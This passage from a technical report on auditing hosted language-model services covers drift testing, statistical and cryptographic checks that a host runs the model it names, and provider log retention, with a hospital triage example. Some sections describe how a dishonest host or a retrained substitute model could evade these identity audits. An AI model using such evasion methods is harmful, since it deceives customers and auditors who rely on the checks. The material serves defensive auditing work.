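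The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed the serving layer or put a different model behind the name. Facchini did not store the model name that the API returned in 2025, and OpenAI's usage records no longer go back that far, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the first answers is the code that requested it. The study also had only one repeat run, so it can't show how much GPT-4.1's answers normally vary.

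Facchini repeated the test on newer models after the same five weeks, and two of them changed more than GPT-4.1 had in a year. The elite effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the increase remained significant in the stricter analysis (p = 0.009 after correction). The API returned the same model name both times. During the second run, the first fifth of the requests took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, so the way Anthropic served them may have changed partway through. Facchini doesn't claim to know whether the larger effect was a lasting change or noise.

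GPT-5.6 Sol's elite effect halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but this change did not pass the stricter analysis. The effect had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run. Facchini attributes this to an unstable model rather than to drift. An unstable model is a problem for a deployer from the start, because a single test run gives a poor baseline.

Other studies have found changes, but most of them can't distinguish drift in a pinned version from a new model behind an alias. In the best-known early work, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. In 2026, as Kaplan reports, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.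 Because they used an alias, the model behind it may have changed between the tests.

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tested GPT models over 18 months on a fixed task, predicting an electrical property of materials. Error size deviated from its average by up to 9% for GPT-4 and up to 43% for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the 43% deviation to a change OpenAI made on 20 November 2024. They identify the models in their results only by family names such as "GPT-4o", so some of the variation may come from aliases that OpenAI redirected to different model versions.

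The supplement to Huang's study of moral judgment includes a case study of a model whose behaviour changed while its identifier stayed the same. Huang therefore treats the date on which the provider served a model as part of what the study measured, along with the model version and request settings. An audit report could do the same by giving the dates of its test runs next to the model ID.

### Whether audit evidence expires

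Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring. According to Facchini, the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. The rule therefore relies on the tool behaving throughout that year as it did when the auditor tested it.

Facchini argues that this assumption is unsafe when the tool depends on a provider's model. Providers compete on cost and capability, so they always have reasons to change their services. They alone decide on the changes, but the employer has to answer for the system. After a change, the audit describes a system that is no longer in use, but neither the audit report nor the model's answers show this.

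In the resulting theory, which Facchini calls "evidence anchoring", how long an audit stays valid depends on whether the property measured belongs to a single model or a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation that answers for the system also controls changes to it. An employer can keep the audited system unchanged if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but not if it calls an API.

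The GPT-4.1 results support this argument only in part. An auditor who reported in 2025 that the model favoured founders from elite universities would still have been right in 2026. Using a limit of 0.20, Facchini's benchmark for a small effect, the auditor would have reached the same verdict in both years. GPT-4.1 funded every founder both times, so a check that counted only acceptances would have found no gap in either year. Specific claims, such as the size of the elite advantage or the preference for French names, were most at risk of becoming outdated.

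How long a result stays valid therefore depends partly on how much change it allows for. If the hospital needs 85% accuracy and measured 90%, a fall of four points would make the 90% figure out of date, but the service would still be accurate enough.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs that used the same start-up pitch, across five providers. Facchini concludes that the preference belongs to the whole class of models, and suggests auditing a provider's successive models rather than only one. Such an audit would suit a regulator who wants to know whether a bias is common. It would be less useful to the hospital, because the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. Even if the hospital knew that every model misses some urgent messages, it would not know how many its own model misses.

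Facchini also cites evidence of stability, a 2025 study by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues that tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in management decisions and found its responses largely consistent between an early and a late version. Facchini's theory, like the study's hypotheses, came after the data from the two Septembers, so those data can't test it independently. The experiment concerned investment, and Facchini did not test any hiring tool that New York's rule covers. The experiment gives a reason to doubt the one-year assumption, but it doesn't show that any particular New York audit has gone out of date.

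A shorter fixed period would not solve the problem, since GPT-4.1 barely changed in five weeks and Claude Fable 5.1 changed a good deal. Facchini instead recommends that deployers repeat an audit after events such as a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the "fingerprint", a code that can identify the serving configuration. That would catch changes that providers announce. GPT-4.1 changed without any such announcement, so the hospital would also need to test at regular intervals.

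### Testing for drift with a reference set

The hospital can keep its 400 labelled messages as a reference set, a fixed collection of test inputs that a deployer reruns to detect drift. In an invented example, the model labelled 360 messages correctly in March (90%) and 336 in September (84%). The hospital should compare the two runs message by message.

| | Correct in September | Wrong in September |
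|---|---|---|
| **Correct in March** | 331 | 29 |
| **Wrong in March** | 5 | 35 |

McNemar's test uses only the 34 messages on which the result changed. If the service had not changed, the model should have lost correct labels about as often as it gained them, roughly 17 times each. Instead it lost 29 and gained 5:

z = (29 − 5) / √(29 + 5) = 24 / 5.83 ≈ 4.1

Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about once in 26,000 comparisons. If the hospital had treated the two percentages as coming from separate sets of messages, z would have been only about 2.5. Pairing the messages makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation between easy and hard messages.

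The calculation assumes that the March run was typical. If the hospital had rewritten its instructions several times and kept the version that scored best on these 400 messages, part of the 90% would be luck. The next run would then probably lose more correct labels than it gained, even if the service had not changed.

For this reason, once the hospital has settled its instructions, it must first run the whole set twice more on one day and use those runs as the baseline. The difference between them shows how much the labels vary when the service has had almost no time to change. The hospital can't wait until it suspects drift, because the old service may no longer exist by then.

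Kaplan calls the comparison of two samples from the same model a null test. In 40 such tests on one set of questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so the average difference was close to zero. The unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points from one server instance to another. A deployer who ran each test only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for drift.

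The hospital can also use the same-day rerun to estimate the smallest drift it could detect. In the study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, the same version of a model gave different answers when rerun in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases, which would mean 11 or 28 unstable labels among the hospital's 400 messages. The standard error of the change in accuracy is roughly the square root of the number of unstable labels, divided by 400. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the size that a test would catch 80% of the time. For the hospital, that is about 2.3 points with 11 unstable labels and 3.7 points with 28. To detect a drift half as large, it would need four times as many messages.

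A result of "no significant change" needs the same care, because it does not show that nothing changed. If 13 messages lost a correct label and 12 gained one, accuracy would have fallen by a quarter of a percentage point, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 1.8. The hospital could then report that it had found no evidence of a fall larger than about 2.3 points.

Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 12 urgent messages lost their correct label while 12 routine messages gained theirs. Accuracy would stay at 90% and McNemar's z would be zero, but 12 more urgent messages would be in the wrong queue. The hospital should test the urgent messages separately, and it would need enough of them to detect a change. If only 100 of the 400 were urgent and 7 of those had unstable labels, it could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points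 or more.

The instructions need to stay identical between runs, even in details that seem harmless. In Huang's study, changing a question from "approve" to "oppose" moved the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, by 0.91 on a scale where the largest possible effect was 1. Part of the effect came from which answer appeared first. If a hospital programmer changed "urgent or routine" to "routine or urgent", the reference set might show a change that the provider did not cause.

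Before blaming the provider for the fall to 84%, the hospital should therefore compare its stored prompts, settings and software versions with those from March. It should also run the set again the same day, in case the first September run was affected by a brief fault. If the fall persists, the hospital can document it for an auditor and have nurses read the messages unsorted while it investigates. It cannot return to the March service by choosing an older model ID, because the ID never changed.

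## Checking that a host runs the model it names

If accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, the cause may be drift, or the host may be running a different model from the one it names. Responses normally include a model name, but the host's software writes it, so an auditor can't treat it as independent evidence of which weights the host ran.

### What a host might run instead

Customers usually pay by the token, so a host makes more money if it runs a cheaper model than the one it names. It could substitute a smaller model for some or all requests, or keep the right model but compress it by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4 (quantization). Some hosts sell compressed versions openly, and some providers say when they reroute requests to another model. An undisclosed change is harder to deal with because the hospital would have no particular reason to look for it.

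The host may not know about the change either. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models locally. According to the report, LM Studio's server ignored the model name in a request if only one model was running.

The hospital's accuracy test could easily miss a partial substitution. Suppose a cheaper model answers one message in ten and sorts 75% correctly, while the right model sorts 90% correctly. Overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 88.5%, sending six more messages in every 400 to the wrong queue. At best, the 400-message test can reliably detect only falls of about 2.3 points or more, so the hospital would probably not notice.

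### Measured differences between hosts

Hosts of the same open-weight model can give noticeably different results. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured 78 endpoints, each a single model served by one host with that host's settings. Nineteen of them ran gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Measure for gpt-oss-120B | Lowest endpoint | Highest endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 41.5% | 51.0% |
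| Score on HumanEval+, a programming test | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Longest input handled with at least 90% accuracy | 90,000 tokens | 130,000 tokens |
| Price per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.65 |

Compression accounts for much of the difference in scores. The six endpoints that ran compressed versions scored an average of 9 points lower on AIME than the 13 that used 16 bits. There was no gap on simple general-knowledge questions, so if the hospital checked a new host with such questions, it might conclude that nothing had changed.

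Gao, Wang and Yu present this as a way to detect undisclosed compression, but the six compressed endpoints carried labels such as "Turbo" or "FP8" (8-bit), so their hosts had disclosed something. The results therefore show how much compression can matter but don't measure how often hosts hide it. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper gives the largest AIME difference as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, and because the competition has only 30 problems, which makes 9.5 points about three problems.

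*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's platform for comparing models, warns that some hosts may serve 8-bit or smaller versions of a model without disclosing it. The warning applies notably to hosts reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The paper doesn't estimate how many hosts do this.

Two hosts running identical weights can also differ. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), Li, He and colleagues studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from their company's AI Ping service. Prices for the same model tended to be close to the developer's official price, while speed, input limits and error messages varied more. A host with a lower input limit might reject a long exchange between a patient and a nurse that another host would accept. Li and colleagues did not check whether the hosts'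 weights matched.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and measured how far the answers departed from those of the reference weights. The scores varied substantially. One host, Groq, had a score consistent with the near-16-bit precision it advertised. A worse score can come from heavy compression or from a harmless difference, such as how the host formats a conversation before passing it to the model.

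In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), a test could tell apart the two hosts in 14 of 15 pairs, even though both hosts in each pair offered the same open-weight model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to compression and to differences in the low-level software that does the arithmetic. A hospital that moved between two of these hosts should therefore expect some difference even if both were honest.

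The evidence of outright deception concerns "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), cited by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, reports that about 45.8% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity. One advertised as GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The 45.8% figure should not be applied to cloud platforms or to a developer's own API, but it is a good reason to avoid resellers whose relationship with the developer is unclear.

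### Comparing answers with the reference weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compare its answers with the host's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in 2024 and found commercial endpoints whose answers deviated from the published weights. Later tests follow the same basic steps:

1. The auditor sends a set of prompts to the host and stores the answers.
2. The auditor runs the published weights on a trusted machine with the same prompts and, as far as possible, the same settings.
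3. A scoring rule turns each answer into a number, because two honest answers to one prompt will often use different words.
4. The auditor decides how large a difference in scores will count as an alarm.

The last step is to set the false-alarm rate, the probability that the test flags a host that is running the right model. A rate of 5% means an average of one false alarm in 20 audits of honest hosts. The test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the host has substituted something. An auditor can always reduce false alarms by requiring a larger difference before the test raises an alarm, but this also reduces power.

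Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test uses 100 prompts. The auditor sends each prompt to the host once and to the reference model 100 times. Each answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where rank 1 is the token the reference model gives the highest probability at that position, rank 2 is the next, and so on.

It then finds where the host's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If the host's answer scores higher than 62 of them and ties with none, its position is 0.62. When the host runs the same model, these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to choose tokens that the reference model ranked lower, so the positions bunch towards 1.

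A standard statistic, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures the bunching. With n prompts and the positions sorted from lowest to highest, r₁ to rₙ, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With only four prompts, evenly spread positions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 would give ω² = 0.02, the smallest possible value. Positions of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 would give 0.78. The auditor raises an alarm if the chance of an honest host producing a value at least as large as the observed one is below 5%.

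Zhu and colleagues ran this test on small models, varied the share of substituted answers from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits. For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, it was 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate. The test was much better at detecting a hidden instruction to ignore safety training, averaging 0.86 to 0.90.

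They also ran the test on commercial hosts. It raised an alarm in 96% of trials on Nebius's version of Llama 3.2 3B and 99% on Novita's, compared with 9% when they ran the model themselves on a different chip. For Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, it raised an alarm in 19% of trials, which they did not count as a significant difference.

An older test, which compared answers character by character, had flagged the Hugging Face service in every trial because its API dropped the space at the start of each answer. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials. A hospital that had accused the host based on the first result would have been objecting to a formatting difference.

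### Planning the number of requests with IRIS

An auditor can run IRIS, the test in Zhang, Zhang and Qin's paper, without the model's weights. The auditor asks the model for something random, such as a string of digits. Models are poor at producing random output, and each departs from randomness in its own way. The auditor first collects these strings from an endpoint trusted to run the claimed model and from likely substitutes. The auditor then trains a program to tell the models apart and sets a cutoff beyond which an answer looks untypical of the claimed model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin call such an answer a "tell".

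The simplest version raises an alarm at the first tell. The number of requests it needs is

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

- m is the number of requests to the host.
- ε is the share of requests that the host sends to the substitute.
- q is the probability that an answer from the substitute is a tell.
- δ is the probability of missing the substitution that the auditor is willing to accept.

If the host substitutes 10% of requests, a fifth of the substitute's answers are tells and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it, then

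m = ln(1/0.05) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 3.00 / 0.02 ≈ 150

Each request has at least a 2% chance of producing a tell, so the chance of seeing none in 150 requests is at most 0.98 to the power of 150, or 4.8%. If the host substituted another model on only 1% of requests, the auditor would need about 1,500 requests.

Sending these 150 requests is the easy part of the audit, because the formula does not account for false alarms. The right model occasionally produces a tell too. If it did so once in 200 answers, an honest host would have a 53% chance of at least one tell in 150 requests, and the test would be useless. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the right model must produce a tell no more than about once in 3,000 answers.

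An auditor needs many trusted answers to show that a tell is this rare. Zhang, Zhang and Qin calculate that 1,000 trusted answers can support an audit of at most 16 requests, and 3,000 can support 50. For 150 requests, the auditor would need about 9,000 trusted answers, none containing a tell.

They therefore used a different rule for their main trial, under which a host may produce some tells but no more than the trusted endpoint did. They built the mixtures themselves from real answers by 17 models. The results with 80 requests were as follows:

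| Share of requests substituted | Power with 80 requests |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.96 |

At 10% substitution, the test would miss the substitution more than two-thirds of the time. Its false alarm rate averaged 1.7% but reached 56% for one pair of models.

Even these results leave out the hardest cases. Of the 272 combinations of claimed model and substitute, Zhang, Zhang and Qin excluded 54 because the substitute's answers did not stand out enough. Many of these involved closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. A host that wanted customers not to notice a substitution would probably choose a cheaper, closely related model, which is where the test is weakest.

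A dishonest host could also recognise requests for random digits, or other unusual test prompts, and send only those to the right model. Zhu and colleagues point out this weakness and use ordinary conversations in their own test to avoid it.

### Allowing for honest differences with API-TAIL

Honest hosts may serve the same model at different temperatures, discourage it from repeating itself or add default instructions. A test that treats one configuration as the only honest one will flag some of these hosts, as happened with the missing space. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish such differences from substitution of another model.

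A changed setting tends to make the whole batch of answers a little more or less surprising to the claimed model. A partial substitution leaves most answers alone and adds a few that are very surprising. API-TAIL therefore scores each answer by

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference weights gave it. Under those weights, the surprise at that point has mean Hₜ and variance σₜ². If the claimed model wrote the answer, z should be close to zero.

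The auditor next finds the single temperature that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. Any answer that still scores above 3 counts as untypical. To decide how many untypical answers should raise an alarm, the auditor runs the weights under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds how many such answers each could produce in an honest audit, and bases the limit on the configuration with the highest number.

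In one trial of 200 short answers, the test would detect a substitution only if more than seven answers stood out. If the host used another model for 10% of requests, about 20 of the answers would come from that model.

Mei and colleagues audited 26 endpoints they considered honest, which offered the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each endpoint. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the chance of detecting it was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings and often close to 100%. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

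All three failures involved the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. On short answers, the test detected it with a power of 0.33 from one host and 0.42 from another. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the power was zero, and doubling the number of requests did not raise it. A host that forgot to upgrade, or kept an old version running for part of its traffic, could pass the audit every time.

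Mei and colleagues could not be certain that each "honest" endpoint ran the right weights, because they relied on the hosts' documentation and a short check of whether the hosts obeyed the temperature setting. They also counted 8-bit versions as legitimate. The test passed 4-bit versions on short answers, so a hospital that had paid for a 16-bit version could not use it to check that it was getting one.

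The table puts the three tests side by side, but their results come from different models and aren't a ranking.

| Test | Requests to the host | What the auditor needs | False-alarm rate | Power at 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100, or 200 in Mei and colleagues' comparison | Reference weights | Set at 5% | 0.00 in Mei and colleagues' comparison |
| IRIS | 80 | A trusted endpoint | 1.7% on average | 0.30, without the hardest pairs |
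| API-TAIL | 200 | Reference weights | Up to 6.9% | 0.69 or more in 13 of 16 settings; 0.00 in the worst |

The rank-based test scored zero because Mei and colleagues widened its limits so that it would also accept every legitimate configuration, which left it unable to detect a 10% substitution. Zhu and colleagues designed the test for an easier task, in which the auditor knows the host's settings. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival test, API-TAIL, at TokenRhythm Technologies, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

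All three would be difficult for the hospital to use. Its service returns one word, "urgent" or "routine", while API-TAIL and the rank-based test scored answers of up to 30 tokens or more. The hospital would have to send other prompts with longer answers, and a host could tell these apart from its normal traffic. The hospital could make this harder by asking for a sentence of explanation with every label, but it would then need to validate the new instructions on its 400 messages.

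If a test raises an alarm, the hospital should first make the same checks as for suspected drift, then ask the host about its settings, precision, default instructions and recent software changes. The test can show that the answers differ from those of the reference weights, but not why, so it isn't enough on its own to support an accusation of fraud.

### Closed models

With a closed model, the auditor has no reference weights, so API-TAIL can't calculate how surprising an answer is, and the rank-based test has no reference model to rank it against. Rerunning the hospital's reference set would detect a later change, but not a cheaper model used from the first day, because the stored answers would have come from that model too.

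IRIS partly avoids this problem because it needs only a trusted endpoint. If the hospital trusted Anthropic's own API, it could compare answers from that API with answers from Claude on Bedrock to check whether the two behaved like the same model. A difference might still come from the serving layer, which Amazon runs separately, rather than the model. The hospital could not check Anthropic's API this way, because it would have nothing more authoritative to compare it with.

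A provider might also train a cheaper model to respond like the expensive one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in which further training enabled a weaker model to pass such audits.

Another approach is to have the provider mark its output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this using the short summaries of reasoning that some models show alongside their answers. Before the service starts, an auditor uses a secret key to select a set of words for each model, then trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, that makes those words slightly more common in its summaries. A reader wouldn't notice the pattern, but the auditor can count the selected words in a summary and check whether the count fits the claimed model.

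In the researchers' tests, the method, SUMMARK, reliably detected substitutes from another model family or of another size, with few false alarms. It requires the provider to give the auditor access to every model in advance and to run the auditor's adapter whenever a model writes a summary. The provider must also have no way to copy the adapter or learn the key. A hospital can't arrange this by itself, although a regulator or a very large customer might.

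SUMMARK also checks only the summary, so a provider could have the right model write it while a cheaper one decided whether the patient's message was urgent. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that proving where the answer came from would require a further link between the answer and the summary, or evidence from the provider's infrastructure. The signal weakens if another model rewrites the summary.

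### Proving a sample of the computations

Verifiable computation lets a provider prove that it ran a particular calculation without revealing all the data it used, so it suits closed models, whose weights can stay secret. But *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier systems based purely on cryptography need a great deal of computing to produce each proof and restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern chips.

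IMMACULATE reduces the cost by asking for proof of only a small random sample of answers. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full-precision model. This commits it to one set of weights without revealing them.
2. While answering each request, the provider records the scores from which it chose each token. It sends the customer a fingerprint of this record with the answer.
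3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and, once an answer has arrived, asks for a proof.
4. The provider recalculates the scores with the committed model, following the same tokens, and proves how far they are from the recorded ones.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many tokens show a large gap.

The proof allows for a gap because rounding makes even an honest host's calculations differ slightly. Guo and colleagues measured how often the gap exceeded their threshold for Llama 3 70B. It did so for 0.017% of tokens when the model ran at 16 bits, 1.7% at 8 bits, and 11% when the much smaller Llama 3 8B took its place.

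Auditing one answer is often not enough to detect a substitution. The method flagged between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from an 8-bit version. The formula for IRIS also applies here. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, a 95% chance of at least one flag requires about 3,000 audited answers when each bad answer has a 1% chance of being flagged, and about 70 when it has a 42% chance.

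Guo and colleagues suggest auditing 3,000 answers a day and rejecting a provider only if more than three are flagged. They estimate that this would wrongly reject an honest provider at most once in ten million audits. Each day, it would have at least a 30% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, so such a provider would be very unlikely to go undetected for a month. The false-alarm estimate depends on extrapolation, because they tested only a few thousand answers and none of the honest ones were flagged.

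In the experiments, keeping the records reduced the provider's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. That excludes the proofs, each of which took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the answer. If an answer takes two seconds, its proof would take 13 to 30 minutes, and 3,000 proofs a day would keep between 28 and 62 machines busy around the clock. This expense is small for a company that answers billions of requests a day, but it could be large for a small host of open-weight models, the kind a hospital might most want to check.

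Guo and colleagues' prototype produces the proofs inside an Intel TDX enclave, a protected part of the processor, so the auditor has to trust Intel's design, although Guo and colleagues say the method needs no trusted hardware. The method also requires that the auditor be honest and that the provider be unable to recognise the auditor's requests before answering them.

Most importantly for a closed model, the fingerprint shows only that the provider kept using the weights it committed to. If the provider committed to a cheaper model at the start, every proof would still be valid. An outsider could detect this substitution for an open-weight model by calculating the fingerprint from the published weights, but somebody would have to inspect a closed model when the provider made the commitment.

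IMMACULATE is a research prototype, and a customer can't add it to an existing API. The provider has to change its serving software, keep the records and answer the auditor's requests for proof. A hospital that wants it would need to find a provider willing to do all this.

### Attestation from the hardware

Attestation provides evidence about every request rather than a sample. It relies on confidential-computing hardware, which has a protected area that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware calculates the software's fingerprint and signs a statement containing it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The hospital's software can check the signature before it sends a patient's message.

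The signed statement shows which software the hardware loaded. It identifies the model only if that software also measures the weights and includes their fingerprint in the statement. For an open-weight model, the hospital can calculate the expected fingerprint from the developer's published files. Compressing the weights changes the fingerprint, so attestation can reveal the 8-bit versions that the statistical tests tend to miss. For a closed model, the developer would have to publish the fingerprint, and the hospital would have to trust that it came from the advertised model.

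The hospital would need to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area instead of the host's description of what it runs. It would also need somebody to read the serving software, because a program with a valid fingerprint could contain a line that sends every tenth request to another machine. The attestation would still correctly show that this program was running.

Attestation also limits the choice of hardware. Guo and colleagues say that among graphics chips, only particular Nvidia models support it, and they estimate the overhead at about 20% on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Companies that run models on other chips, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Inferentia, would need an expensive redesign to adopt the same approach. A host may therefore be able to offer attestation for one model but not for another that runs on different machines.

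A host's claim to offer "confidential" AI isn't specific enough for an auditor. Before the hospital pays extra for such a service, it should ask the host:

- Does the attestation cover the graphics chip that runs the model, or only the ordinary processor beside it?
- Does it include a fingerprint of the weights, and who published the value to compare it with?
- Can an outside expert read the serving software and rebuild it to get the same fingerprint?
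- Does the attestation belong to the machine at the other end of the hospital's own encrypted connection? Otherwise the host could present a valid statement from one machine and answer from another.

If the answers are satisfactory, the hospital can store the attestation with each label. An auditor investigating the message about the tight chest could then find out which weights were used to sort it without relying on the model name the host reports. The hospital could also run an open-weight model on its own server. It would then not have to trust a host, but it would have to keep its own evidence of which weights were used.

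## What is logged, who holds it and for how long

The auditor investigating the message about the tight chest can only use evidence that someone stored at the time. There may be up to four kinds of record, and a supplier who promises "full logging" could mean any of them.

### Four records of one message

| Record | What it contains | Who can read it | How an outside auditor gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
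| Deployer's own log | Requests, answers and what the workflow did with them | The deployer | From the deployer |
| Host's content log | Copies of requests and answers stored for the customer | The deployer, until they expire | From the deployer, as an export |
| Administrative log | Logins, new API keys, changed settings | The deployer's administrators | From the deployer, as an export |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Requests, answers and classifier results kept to detect misuse | The provider | From the provider, if it agrees or has to |

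The administrative log wouldn't contain the patient's message, but it might show that someone had switched off content logging the day before. The abuse-monitoring log might contain the message, but the provider keeps that log for its own purposes. The auditor would need the provider's cooperation, a contractual right or a court order to see it.

### What each platform keeps

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API requests for up to 30 days by default, according to its documentation of 6 November 2026. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Whether it also stores a copy for the customer depends on the endpoint, the address to which software sends a particular kind of request.

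| OpenAI endpoint | Abuse-monitoring log | Copy stored for the customer | Zero data retention available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 30 days | 30 days by default | Yes |
| Chat Completions | 30 days | None, with small exceptions | Yes |
| Decisions | 30 days | None, with small exceptions | Yes |
| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
| Batches | 30 days | Until deleted | No |

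OpenAI made its Decisions endpoint generally available on 22 October. It returns answers in a fixed form, so it would suit a service that needs only "urgent" or "routine", but it would leave the hospital without a stored copy. If a programmer used the Batches endpoint to rerun the 400 test messages, those patients' messages would stay at OpenAI until somebody deleted them.

Anthropic's default is harder to establish. Its *API and data retention* (10 November 2026) says that Anthropic does not retain prompts and answers by default, except for "Covered Models", its most capable models, which require 30 days' retention. However, Anthropic's settings page labels 30-day retention "standard". *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also tells customers without a zero-retention arrangement that the 30-day rule changes nothing for them, which suggests that Anthropic already kept their data.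 The hospital should ask Anthropic which default applies to its account.

Anthropic's Compliance API lets compliance teams export whole conversations from Claude Enterprise, its chat product for companies. For requests sent with an API key, it returns only administrative events, not prompts or answers, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. Anthropic keeps those events for six years, but recording starts only when the customer switches it on. The hospital could therefore use the export to find out years later who created the key its service used, but not to recover the messages the service had sorted. OpenAI's export of the same name had a similar limit in 2025, covering ChatGPT's business workspaces but not API traffic.

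Anthropic is also testing a way to send records of API traffic to a monitoring service the customer chooses. Organisations that use its arrangement for American health data can export metadata this way, but the feature isn't approved for the health data itself. A hospital using that arrangement would have to record the messages in its own software.

On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company provides the logging. In 2025, content logging was off by default on both. Bedrock customers could turn on "model invocation logging", which copied requests and answers to storage in their own AWS account. Google's customers could have them written to a table in BigQuery, Google's database service. Microsoft's built-in diagnostic logs recorded details like the time of a request but not its text, so customers who wanted the text had to capture it themselves. These defaults may have changed,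 so the auditor should check the current settings in the hospital's account.

| Platform | Content log for the customer | Provider's copy for safety monitoring | Administrative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 30 days by default on Responses; none on some other endpoints | Up to 30 days | Available once switched on |
| Claude API | None by default; export in beta | 30 days for Covered Models; unclear for others | 6 years, once switched on |
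| Amazon Bedrock | Off by default; stored in the customer's AWS account | 30 days for Covered Models, held in AWS | 90 days by default |
| Google Cloud (Google managed) | Off by default; stored in the customer's BigQuery | 30 days for Covered Models, held in Google Cloud | 400 days for administrative changes |
| Microsoft Foundry | Text absent from built-in logs | 30 days for Covered Models | 90 days by default |

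The entries on Covered Models, on Anthropic's logs and on OpenAI's retention periods reflect terms in November 2026. The others date from 2025.

Such a comparison can go out of date within two months. In the 9 September version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company's arrangement for American health data did not cover Claude in Microsoft Foundry. By 10 November the arrangement did cover it, but still excluded Claude Platform on AWS.

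### Zero data retention and its exceptions

A hospital has good reason to want zero data retention, because each extra copy of a patient's message could leak. But without the provider's copy, an auditor has nothing to check the hospital's log against. If the log shows that the model answered "urgent", nobody outside the hospital can confirm it. Ordinary retention only postpones this problem. If the provider deletes its copy after 30 days and the patient complains after six weeks, that copy will be gone before anyone needs to check it.

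Software that uses OpenAI's Responses endpoint can be set to have OpenAI store each answer, but OpenAI ignores that setting once the hospital has zero data retention. If the hospital had been relying on those stored answers as its log, it would have to start keeping its own before making the switch.

Zero retention also has exceptions, some of which matter to a hospital. Anthropic may keep requests and answers for up to two years if its automated systems flag them, and a message about an overdose might be flagged. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review. A reviewer could see a parent's photograph of a child's rash if the scanner flagged it by mistake.

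Some features have to store data to work, so a zero data retention arrangement doesn't cover them. Anthropic still lets customers with that arrangement use these features. Its batch service, for example, keeps their data for 29 days. But under Anthropic's health-data arrangement, a request to the batch service returns an error, so the hospital would find out at once that the service isn't covered.

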